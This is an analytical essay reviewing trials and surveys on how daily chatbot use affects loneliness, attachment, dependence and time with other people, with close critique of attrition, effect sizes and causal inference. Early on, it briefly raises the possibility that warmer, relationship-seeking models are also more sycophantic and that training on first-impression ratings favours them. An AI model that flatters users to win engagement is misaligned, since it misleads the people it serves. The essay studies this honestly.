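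Companies usually train language models partly on comparisons by users or paid raters, making the kinds of replies people prefer more likely. These judgements mostly come from single interactions, which is when Kirk and colleagues argue that relationship-seeking looks best. In their trial, its lead in engagingness was 11 points on the first day and about 4 at the end, so first-day ratings alone would have overstated its eventual lead.

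The mismatch would matter more as people use AI for longer. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, by Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, describes a shift from one-off, transactional exchanges to sustained social engagement. A company that still tests each reply on its own would then be testing a kind of exchange its users rarely have.

But the relationship-seeking versions were still more engaging at the twentieth conversation, by a smaller margin. If the trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about 12 more conversations, though people's ratings may well have levelled off before then. The trial therefore shows that first impressions exaggerate the advantage, but gives no evidence that they favour the wrong chatbot. The exaggeration matters most when friendliness has a drawback. If a warmer model is also more sycophantic, a company might accept that for an 11-point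 advantage but not for a 4-point one.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain why AI models have become more sociable. The 100 models they tested averaged the equivalent of λ = 0.3, not far from the 0.5 that people found most engaging. This is consistent with their explanation, but also with companies making their chatbots friendly on purpose. If people dislike very strong relationship-seeking from the start, training on first impressions should keep models from developing it.

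Measuring people's reactions for longer wouldn't help if a company measured the wrong ones. If it judged a chatbot by how many users came back after a month, a chatbot that people enjoyed less but missed more could do well. To avoid rewarding such a chatbot, the company would also have to ask users whether they still enjoyed the conversations and whether their lives were going any better.

Kirk and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that people grew to like the relationship-avoiding versions. A company could use a steering vector to offer something similar without retraining the whole model. But these participants were paid £12 an hour, and ordinary users who found a chatbot cold might have deleted it within a day.

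## Randomised trials of daily use over two to five weeks

Everyone in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues used a chatbot, so the results couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one. In five other trials, researchers asked people to talk to a chatbot every day for two to five weeks. Four had a comparison group that did something else, such as playing word games or carrying on as usual. Three of those four measured loneliness, and daily chatbot use didn't reduce it in any of them. In the largest, loneliness went up. People reported growing more attached to their chatbots, though most of the evidence comes from one small trial.

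### More attached but no more dependent

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) was the longest of the five trials and took place in the summer of 2024. For five weeks, one group talked to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini or Inflection's Pi for at least ten minutes a day. The researchers picked the chatbot and suggested five kinds of conversation, including talking through personal struggles and trying to make friends with it. A comparison group used the internet and AI as usual.

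About a quarter of participants dropped out, leaving 89 daily users and 60 people in the comparison group. The researchers recruited lonely people and balanced the groups by gender, previous AI use and mental health conditions. They don't specify how much of the group assignment was random, so this trial is less clearly randomised than the other four.

The table shows how much ratings changed between the first survey and the last. The differences are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

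| Measure | Daily users | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | +60.8% | +27.8% | 33.0 (2.3 to 63.7) |
| Perceived empathy | +34.7% | +8.9% | 25.8 (10.8 to 40.8) |
| Satisfaction | +17.9% | +6.6% | 11.3 (0.2 to 22.3) |
| Human-like behaviour | +23.1% | +8.4% | 14.7 (−6.0 to 35.3) |
| Dependence | +9.0% | +9.7% | −0.7 (−11.7 to 10.3) |

The percentages overstate the changes. Attachment averaged 2.58 out of 5, which is below neutral, and only 36 of the 89 daily users agreed at the end that they felt attached. The percentages also seem to be averages of each person's own change, which can rise even when the average rating stays the same. If one person goes from 1 to 2 (+100%) and another goes from 2 to 1 (−50%), the average change is +25%. This may be why attachment appeared to rise by 27.8% in the comparison group, a change that wasn't statistically significant.

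In addition, daily users rated their assigned chatbot, while the comparison group rated AI in general. A new Pi user has little reason to feel attached to it, while someone who has used ChatGPT for a year may already be about as attached as they will ever be. Part of the difference between the groups could therefore come from getting to know a new product, and might have appeared even if the daily users had asked only for recipes. Consistent with this, people who already used AI more than once a week gained less attachment, by an estimated 0.78 points out of 5.

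The evidence is stronger for perceived empathy than for attachment. Daily users rated their chatbot's empathy 0.52 points higher out of 5 than the comparison group did, after adjustment for initial ratings. Chandra and colleagues compared the groups on 20 measures, so at least one difference would probably look significant by chance. The empathy result would remain significant after a strict correction for this, but the attachment result wouldn't.

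None of the gaps between the groups grew reliably over the weeks, though. Daily users' opinions seem to have improved early and then held, which looks more like a corrected first impression than a slowly deepening bond. Of the 59 daily users who came to see the chatbot as more empathetic and found that it met or exceeded their expectations, 22 had expected little or no emotional intelligence from it. But with only 149 people, the researchers could easily have missed a slow increase.

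The dependence questionnaire in Chandra and colleagues' trial covered symptoms such as excessive use, loss of control and withdrawal. About 15% of each group had at least one symptom at the end. Withdrawal symptoms rose by a statistically significant 18.4% among daily users, but they also rose by 16.1% in the comparison group, so the increase is weak evidence that five weeks of emotional conversation causes withdrawal. Still, people who can open the chatbot whenever they like have little chance to find out how they would feel without it, and one ChatGPT user wrote at the end, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night." The interval for dependence is also wide enough to include a modest increase.

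Daily users became more comfortable than the comparison group about discussing stress, health and personal struggles with AI, but comfort with seeking companionship from it fell slightly in both groups. On average, daily users seem to have found the chatbot more helpful than they had expected without coming to want it as a friend. Among them, 32.6% agreed that AI was a primary source of emotional support, compared with 8.3% of the comparison group. This difference is less striking because the researchers had asked daily users to use AI for emotional support every day.

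### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a purpose-built companion, or play the New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Of these, 155 (85%) finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. Both groups did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The $110 payment, weekly bonuses and required time-stamped screenshots gave them reasons to keep going.

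Over the three weeks, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure that covers friendships, family relationships and a sense of belonging. They also reported similar effects of their daily task on their social lives. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. A large effect on loneliness is therefore unlikely, but a small increase or decrease is possible.

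On day 7, Replika users had a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game players did (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). The gap was similar on day 14 and gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, but participants weren't asked whose company they wanted. Replika may have made its users more sociable or reminded them of something they lacked.

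Participants also rated how human-like Replika seemed, and whether it could feel, plan and be conscious. The paper's analysis of trends omits these ratings, so it doesn't show whether people anthropomorphised Replika more or less as the weeks passed. People who wanted company at the start of the study tended to credit Replika with more human qualities (a correlation of 0.40), but people who were lonely at the start did not (0.03). This doesn't fit well with the idea that loneliness itself makes people anthropomorphise. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that people anthropomorphise because they are motivated to connect, and that some lonely people have lost this motivation.

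People who anthropomorphised Replika more also thought it had affected their social lives more (correlation 0.52), usually for the better. The correlation between anthropomorphism and a perceived positive effect was 0.61 on day 7 and 0.71 on day 21. However, anthropomorphism was unrelated to scores on the social health questionnaire, which asked about the relationships themselves.

These correlations fit Guingrich and Graziano's hypothesis that anthropomorphism helps explain the link between wanting company and reporting social effects. In their statistical model, it accounts for 57% of that link. But they randomised who used Replika, not how much users anthropomorphised it, so users might have credited Replika with more of a mind because they felt it had helped them.

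Some people may also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. In the word-game group, people who attributed more human qualities to the games also reported larger social effects (a correlation of 0.33), and it is unlikely that seeing human qualities in a word game caused those effects. The correlation was stronger for Replika, so this tendency probably doesn't explain all of it, but it could explain a good part.

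### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. The analysis included 981 people, an average of 109 in each of the nine combinations. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about eleven per person per day.

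In the revised version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People did not fare measurably worse when assigned to talk to ChatGPT about personal rather than impersonal matters, or to use an engaging voice rather than text. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics made people rely on their chatbot more, but their study had about twice as many participants and divided them among fewer kinds of topic.

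The trial can't show whether people should use ChatGPT at all, because everyone in it did. Guingrich and Graziano note that loneliness and socialising with other people both fell very slightly over the month across all nine groups. Either change might have happened without ChatGPT. In the week-long study with Jessie, for example, loneliness fell at about the same rate among people who never talked to the chatbot.

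Shi and colleagues evidently analysed the same trial, since their 28-day study also had 981 participants, the same three kinds of topic and data from OpenAI. They found that people's preferences for whom to talk to about personal issues shifted away from humans and towards AI, but only when conversations had turned personal. A month of using ChatGPT could therefore have changed whom people would turn to with their problems without measurably changing how lonely they were. A trial that measured only well-being could miss this change.

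The analysis also leaves out about 61% of the people who enrolled. If people who disliked their assigned voice or topic were more likely to leave, the remaining groups would look more alike than the original ones, and the analysis could miss real differences between conditions.

### Why heavier use is not a randomised result

The most widely repeated finding from Fang and colleagues is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, whichever condition they were in. This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers assigned the kind of use but not the amount. They set a minimum of five minutes a day, and participants decided how much longer to talk.

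Suppose Ruth joins the trial and her mother goes into hospital in the second week. Ruth stops seeing friends, talks to ChatGPT for an hour every night, and ends the month lonelier than she began it. Her data would suggest that heavy use makes people lonely, even if ChatGPT was the one thing that helped. The researchers can adjust for how lonely she was on the first day, but that doesn't remove the effect of her mother going into hospital later.

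Heavy use could also have made people lonelier. If Ruth spends an hour a night with ChatGPT, she isn't phoning anyone during that hour. The effect could also run both ways, with loneliness making people talk to the chatbot more and the talking then making them lonelier. All of these explanations predict the same correlation, so it can't help us choose between them.

Guingrich and Graziano report that the associations between use and these outcomes were also small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06. A few people having a very bad month could produce associations this weak.

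Researchers would have to randomise the amount of use to find out what heavy use does. They could ask one group to talk to ChatGPT for five minutes a day and another for forty, or give one group a daily limit. People wouldn't follow these instructions fully, but the researchers could still compare everyone told to use it more with everyone told to use it less. Ruth would then be equally likely to be in either group, whatever happened to her mother.

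### A chatbot, a fellow student or a journal

In the trial by Li and colleagues, 296 first-semester university students used the messaging app Discord every day for two weeks. Some texted a chatbot called Sam, some texted another first-year student picked at random, and some wrote one-sentence journal entries. The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend and had expected it to help about as much as the fellow student.

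According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, students who texted a peer were less lonely after two weeks than at the start, and felt less isolated than the journal writers. Students who texted the chatbot Sam were no less lonely than at the start, and about as lonely as the journal writers. Their negative moods eased just after a conversation, as they did for students who texted a peer, but these brief improvements didn't add up to a lasting one. The same was true in the week with Jessie.

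The University of British Columbia's release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. However, students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back".

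That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a fellow student differs from Sam in many other ways. Both students were new to university, so they had plenty in common, and they could meet for lunch. A student who made a friend this way would be less lonely even if the texting itself had no effect. The trial is a fair test of two things a university could offer new students, but a less clear test of whether texting with a human is better than texting with an AI.

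A cleaner comparison would use human partners who lived far away and never met the students in person. It would probably show a smaller advantage for human partners, although people would probably still recommend introducing students to their neighbours instead.

Each group had about 100 students, which is enough to detect a moderate effect but not a small one. The abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, describes the results as "initial evidence" that texting a peer "may be more effective", a more cautious claim than news headlines made.

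### A month of personal conversations in France

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports by far the largest of the five trials, with 12,365 adults in France. The researchers asked half of them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. At the end, the chatbot group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the comparison group, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) adds that the chatbot group spent less time with friends and family.

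The researchers set out competing predictions in advance in their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words and cope with them, or might lead them to ruminate, going over the same problems without resolving them. AI might give people the confidence to see others more, or it might replace that contact. The results fit the two pessimistic predictions. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out.

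People nonetheless rated the conversations as pleasant. Osmonbekov writes that they thought the conversations had gone better than they would have with a human, but the plan includes only a rating of how pleasant the AI conversations were, with no human conversations for comparison. Even so, the rating shows that people can enjoy the conversations and end up worse off.

The direction of the results doesn't show how much worse off participants were. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to complete the study, enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. On a loneliness scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, that is about 0.12 points, too small for anyone to notice in themselves. In a trial this size, even a very small effect can be very unlikely to be due to chance. An effect of that size could matter across millions of users, but it wouldn't be a good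 reason for one person to delete an app.

A small effect would also reconcile this trial with the smaller ones. Guingrich and Graziano would probably have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and so would Li and colleagues. Their results make a big increase in loneliness unlikely but are consistent with a slight one.

Fréget and colleagues report adverse effects in every category of outcome. These outcomes are not fully independent, because someone who feels lonely is also likely to report less satisfaction with life. The dinners are the most useful outcome, since it is easier to count meals than to judge how lonely one has been. They make it less likely that a month of discussing their feelings just made people more aware of loneliness they already had. But participants counted the dinners from memory of the previous week, and people who feel lonely may remember more lonely dinners.

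The trial's planned analysis avoids the problem with heavier use. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare everyone they had asked to talk to an AI with everyone they hadn't, whether or not people did as they were asked. In this kind of comparison, called an intention-to-treat analysis, someone who gave up after three days still counts as part of the chatbot group. If many people gave up, the comparison will understate the effect of daily conversations on those who have them, but the two groups remain comparable.

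The researchers asked participants how many days they had complied, but comparing people who talked to the AI on all 28 days with those who did so on only five would not isolate the effect of use. People who keep up a daily task for a month may be more conscientious than those who don't, or may go out less in the evening, in which case time alone would partly explain how often they talked to the AI.

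### Compared with what?

The studies by Li and colleagues and by Fréget and colleagues have different findings, although journalists often cite them together as evidence that chatbots don't cure loneliness. One found that using a chatbot was no better than keeping a journal, and the other found that it was worse than carrying on as usual. Either finding could be true without the other.

Fréget and colleagues had no diary group, so they can't separate the effects of the chatbot itself from the effects of something it shares with keeping a diary, such as dwelling on one's problems every evening. Suppose that after a month, loneliness averaged 40 out of 100 among people who carried on as usual and 43 among people who talked to a chatbot about their lives. If people who wrote about their lives in a diary also averaged 43, the likely cause would be something the two activities share. If the diary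 writers averaged 40, the likely cause would be something about the chatbot.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, had no group that did nothing, so their trial could not detect a benefit that the chatbot shared with the daily journal entry. A shared benefit seems unlikely, because writing one sentence a day is a very small intervention and students who used the chatbot were no less lonely than at the start. But new students' loneliness may rise or fall over their first semester without any intervention, so that result could be better or worse than what would have happened without the chatbot.

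| Trial | Chatbot and length | People analysed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for five weeks | 149 | Use as usual | More attachment, no clear difference in dependence |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika for three weeks | 155 | Word games | No clear difference in loneliness or social health |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT for four weeks | 981 | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
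| Li and colleagues | Sam for two weeks | 296 | A fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | Worse than the student, much like the journal |
| Fréget and colleagues | An AI tool of their choice for 28 days | 12,365 | Life as usual | More loneliness and more dinners alone |

Word games control for the time and attention that a chatbot takes up. Both groups in that trial spent ten minutes a day typing on a device, so if that much screen time makes people see their friends less, it would have affected both equally. The trial could then find no difference even if Replika was worse than no app. The comparison is therefore good for identifying what is special about a companion chatbot, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to download any app at all.

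Asking the comparison group to carry on as usual is closer to the choice most people face, but usual life now includes AI. Some people in the French comparison group presumably talked to ChatGPT about their problems on their own during the month. The trial therefore measures the effect of having additional personal conversations with AI, beyond those people would have had anyway. The effect of having some rather than none could be larger.

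People in a comparison group with no task also know that they have none. Participants who have spent a month on a daily task may feel they ought to report a change, and those who have heard that chatbots make people lonely may report feeling lonelier. Giving the comparison group word games or journals reduces this problem because everyone then has a task. Perhaps the best design would have three groups, one with a chatbot, one with a diary of similar length and one with no task. If the French trial had included a diary group of a few thousand people, it would have answered both questions.

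The choice of comparison also affects how habit-forming a chatbot looks. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had kept using the chatbot, while 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%) had kept playing. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that Replika is no more habit-forming than word games. In the trial by Li and colleagues, however, more students kept using the chatbot than kept writing in the journal, according to UBC, and those with a human partner were the most likely to continue. Neither word games nor a journal is a very demanding standard for judging how habit-forming a chatbot is.

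### Does assigned use resemble chosen use?

Only 22% continued using Replika, so most people in the trial were using an app they would soon have dropped if nobody had been paying them. If Replika affected only the people who wanted to keep using it, even a substantial effect of 0.5 standard deviations on them would average 0.11 across the whole group, which a trial of 155 people would very probably miss.

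People who would choose a chatbot also expect different things from it than people who would choose a human. Before the conversations began, Shi and colleagues asked 1,894 people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with an AI or with a human. On average, people expected the human to be more supportive (by 0.43 standard deviations) but more judgemental (by 0.71). Those who preferred to talk to an AI expected it to be less judgemental, more confidential and better at giving advice. Those who preferred a human expected little difference in how judgemental the two would be, and thought the human would give better support and advice. A trial that assigns everyone a chatbot therefore includes many people who don't think they need what it offers.

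Trials that assign people to use a chatbot probably underestimate how attached willing users become, because in experiments by Shi and colleagues, only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. The direction of the error is harder to guess for loneliness. Willing users might benefit more because they enjoy the conversations, or be harmed more because they let the conversations replace other people.

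Trial participants also differ from voluntary users in when they talk to the chatbot. People who use one by choice tend to open it when they want something from it, perhaps after an argument or when they can't sleep, but a participant with a daily quota has to find something to say even when nothing is wrong. If rumination explains the French results, the quota could be part of the cause, since participants might have spent some evenings looking for a problem to discuss. Someone who talked to ChatGPT only after a bad day might not have the same experience.

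The trials differ in how much they left to participants. The French participants had to converse daily but picked their own AI tool and personal topics. Guingrich and Graziano chose the app but gave no prompts. Fang and colleagues gave most participants a topic, a daily prompt to start from, and an assigned text or voice mode. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper on that trial, acknowledges that this may have produced unnatural use, with people discussing things that didn't interest them in a voice they wouldn't have picked. The researchers expected this to reduce the emotional use they observed, and thought 28 days might be too short for well-being to change.

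Assigned use is still worth studying. A university considering giving every new student a chatbot needs to know what happens when people get one without asking, and the trial by Li and colleagues is good evidence that it should introduce students to other people instead. These trials are much less useful to someone who already talks to Replika every night, because hardly any participants were like that.

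Researchers could come closer to studying voluntary use by recruiting people who want a companion chatbot and randomly assigning them to get it immediately or after two months. Those with access could use it as much or as little as they liked, and researchers could compare them with those still waiting to estimate the effect of having access. This design wouldn't work for people who already have a companion chatbot. Researchers would have to randomly assign some of them to stop using it.

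## Surveys and usage records that follow users for months

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with ChatGPT users. They became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks, though most had used it mainly for work. Most research on people who choose to use chatbots involves no intervention and relies on panel surveys or chat records. This research covers much longer periods than the trials and suggests that lonely people later use chatbots more for company. It is less clear whether the chatbots then make them lonelier, partly because people's lives change between surveys and many participants stop answering.

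### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use?

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 (46%) answered all four. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. They could use any chatbot or none. In each survey, 26% to 30% had used one socially, and the average frequency didn't change significantly over the year.

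A single survey can't show whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the other way round, but with several surveys, researchers can check what happens next. The simplest model uses two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness

The multipliers a and c account for people's tendency to stay much as they were, while b and d measure how chatbot use and loneliness predict each other over time. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour both rate their loneliness at 3 out of 5 in January, but only Ruth uses a chatbot for company. If people like Ruth tend to be lonelier by May than people like her neighbour, b is positive and chatbot use predicts later loneliness. To estimate d, researchers compare people who used chatbots equally in January but weren't equally lonely. If the lonelier ones use chatbots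 more by May, loneliness predicts later use. Both can be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use might each increase the other.

But Ruth may also differ from her neighbour in some lasting way. Perhaps she is shy, which makes her both lonelier and fonder of chatbots. With three or more surveys, researchers can estimate each person's usual loneliness and chatbot use, then check whether Ruth is lonelier than usual in May after using chatbots more than usual in January. Her shyness can't explain that, because it already affects what is usual for her. Folk and Dunn describe their results as increases in use and in loneliness, which suggests they made this kind of comparison.

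One measure of loneliness was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. By this measure, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later.

Something else that changed between surveys could still be responsible. Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events, such as moving, a breakup or becoming a parent, and people didn't use chatbots more after these events. But a less obvious change, such as losing touch with a close friend, could increase both chatbot use and loneliness.

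### Why two measures of loneliness gave different answers

Folk and Dunn also used a broader measure of how socially connected people felt. People who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a drop in connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure reflects a stable self-image, which chatbot use is unlikely to change. After a few evenings alone with a chatbot, a user might say she has felt isolated lately but still see herself as someone with friends. If Dunn is right, the two results are compatible.

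The single question could also have produced a false effect. The model uses it to compare people who were equally lonely at the start, but one question measures loneliness imprecisely. Suppose Ruth's true loneliness is 3.4 and her neighbour's is 2.6, so both answer 3 in January. Ruth uses a chatbot more because she is lonelier. By May neither has changed, but across many such pairs, people like Ruth will sometimes answer 4 and people like her neighbour will sometimes answer 2. This gap would look like an effect of the chatbot, although the difference in loneliness already existed in January. A broader questionnaire should reduce this error because it would better distinguish Ruth from her neighbour at the start.

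It's hard to choose between these explanations, and the broader measure may have missed a small effect. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. In the French trial, people became lonelier after a month of assigned conversations, which is some independent evidence that chatbots can increase loneliness. But the survey is better evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use, since that result appeared with both measures.

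A larger survey, which followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months, also found different results at a single point in time than over the whole period (*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, 2025). At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier, and lonelier people had lower well-being, but the researchers found no such link over the six months. They suggest that the effects may be short-lived, but the same results would appear if lonely people had more reason to ask a chatbot for advice. The study also counts asking questions as a social use, so many of these users may have wanted only information.

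### A year with Character.AI

Most of the people Folk and Dunn surveyed didn't use chatbots socially. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people who were much more likely to do so. They used Prolific to recruit Americans who had been on Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Of the 1,182 people who completed the first survey, about half had used the app for over a year. About 12 months later, 439 answered a second survey, and 331 of them still used the app.

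Both times, participants described their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, which the researchers sorted with the help of language models. The table shows the descriptions given by the 331 people who were still users.

| Description | First survey | About a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive companion | 40.2% | 42.3% |
| Tool, assistant or system | 43.8% | 40.5% |
| Adviser | 7.6% | 7.3% |
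| Romantic or intimate partner | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Casual conversation partner | 3.6% | 2.7% |

These figures barely changed, but the number of people whose description showed any sign of companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). The number who described more than one type of use also rose, from 153 to 180. Someone who wrote "tool" the first time and "tool, friend" the second would add to both increases. That person may have grown closer to the chatbot, or may just have written a fuller answer.

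Percentages can also stay stable while individuals change, because some people stop seeing the chatbot as a companion while others start. The statistical link between a person's first and second descriptions was only moderate (0.37, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position). If we treat that figure as a simple correlation, we can estimate that roughly four in five people who described a companion in the first survey did so again in the second, and that nearly half of those who hadn't described one at first did so later.

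### How an average can rise when nobody changes

Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, can make people seem to grow closer to a chatbot when they haven't. Suppose 100 users rate their closeness to a chatbot on a seven-point scale. Half choose 7 and half choose 3, for an average of 5. Over the next year, 40 of the users who chose 3 get bored and leave, and everyone else's rating stays the same. The average rises to (50 × 7 + 10 × 3) / 60, or about 6.3.

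The distortion could be even larger when only 331 of the original 1,182 people are still current users. If the original group had been split in the same way, 591 people would have chosen 7, and all 331 remaining users could come from those 591. The average could then rise from 5 to 7 without anyone changing their mind.

For the relationship descriptions, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same 331 people at both times. In the example, that method would correctly show no change among the 60 who stayed. But it would miss any change among the 40 who left, even if their ratings had fallen from 3 to 1 before they left.

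The 66% figure for some companionship therefore applies only to people who kept using chatbots and kept answering surveys. If the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots count as having no companion, the figure falls to 49% of those who returned to the survey. The views of the other 743 are unknown, so the share of the original group who still had a chatbot companion could range from 18%, if none of the 743 did, to 81%, if all of them did.

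In this study, the two kinds of loss also removed different people.

| Stage | People | Who was less likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 1,182 | – |
| Answered the second survey | 439 | Heavier users, people with higher well-being, men, people with partners |
| Still used chatbots | 331 | Lighter users, non-binary people |

Heavier users were less likely to answer the second survey, but those who did were more likely to have kept using chatbots. These effects work in opposite directions, so the 331 people who remained could be either more or less attached than the people who started.

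Most of the dropout had little to do with chatbots. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Of the roughly 478 people they could have reached, 439 (92%) remained in the study.

Even so, the people who dropped out weren't typical. Perhaps some had hurried through the first survey agreeing with everything, which would have made them look like happy, heavy users. The average answers weakly support this. Agreement with "I feel good most of the time" fell from 4.93 to 4.43 out of 7 between the first and second surveys, but agreement with "I feel bad most of the time" hardly differed. If people had become unhappier, both answers should have moved. The largest drop, from 4.03 to 2.84, was in agreement with "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots". These averages compare everyone who started with the minority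 who returned, so they don't measure changes in people's feelings.

The researchers tried to correct for attrition. They estimated how likely each person was to return, based on factors such as well-being, chatbot use and past activity on Prolific, and added a correction based on these estimates to their models. Activity on Prolific is useful because it strongly predicts who returns but probably has little to do with how people feel about a chatbot. The correction still depends on assumptions about the people who left, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't remove every bias.

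### What heavy early use predicted

Zhang and colleagues measured "interaction intensity" with seven questions, including how long people chatted each day, how far chatbots had become part of their routines, and whether they would be sorry to lose them. People who scored one standard deviation above average in the first survey tended to score 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. They also tended to use chatbots more for companionship (0.32) and to be more comfortable with self-disclosure (0.28), even after the researchers accounted for earlier levels of both.

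One plausible interpretation is that heavy use leads people to seek companionship from a chatbot, whatever they first wanted from it. But the questions about intensity of use also partly measured companionship. One asked how many chatbots people felt at ease talking to about private matters. Someone who scored highly may already have been using a chatbot for companionship without having reported it, especially since the first survey made people choose a single main reason for using chatbots.

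The results also partly reflect who quit. Zhang and colleagues gave the 108 people who had quit a zero for intensity, companionship and self-disclosure. Current users averaged about 4.9 on the self-disclosure questions, so the zeros strongly affected the results. Because lighter users were more likely to quit, early intensity would have predicted later self-disclosure even if nobody who stayed had changed. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that these people had stopped using Character.AI and in another that they no longer used chatbots. If some had moved to ChatGPT or Replika, their zeros would be wrong.

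Among the 331 who continued, early intensity still predicted later self-disclosure, though less strongly (0.19). It also predicted companionship use when people rated it themselves (0.28), but the link was weak and no longer significant when the researchers identified companionship use from people's keywords (0.10). The evidence that heavy use leads to companionship use is therefore mixed, even among those who continued.

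According to social penetration theory, self-disclosure should come before closeness, but the support for this is also inconsistent. Early self-disclosure didn't predict later companionship use in the full group of 439. It did among the 331, but only when people rated their own companionship use. Half the participants had been using Character.AI for more than a year before the first survey, so any early burst of self-disclosure was probably long over.

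### Less time with other people

Time spent with a chatbot can displace time with other people. In the second survey, Zhang and colleagues asked how much time people spent with others in person each day. Those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying these gives the indirect link between chatbot use and well-being through time with people:

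−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02

If intensity were one standard deviation higher, this path would account for a reduction in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.03 points on the seven-point scale, far too little for anyone to notice. The results for companionship and self-disclosure were about the same.

In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, less time with people accounted for only about a quarter of the association between intensity of chatbot use and lower well-being. This doesn't support their claim that it "mainly explained" the association. The direct link that remained (−0.06) wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero, and among the 331 current users it was larger (−0.11) and significant.

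The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, even though the surveys were a year apart. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, alongside the later measures of chatbot use and well-being. Some people may therefore have turned to Character.AI because they were already seeing less of others. Early chatbot use had no significant direct link to well-being a year later.

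Still, displacement is a reasonable explanation for at least part of the association. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. If that is typical, people may lose contact with others through ordinary use of an assistant, even if they don't treat it as a friend.

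### An earlier survey of what are probably the same people

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reports a single survey of 1,131 Character.AI users and was published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. People who mainly wanted companionship from chatbots had lower well-being, particularly if they used them intensively. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, who leads the lab: "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Because the team surveyed users only once, the study can't show that chatbots caused the lower well-being.

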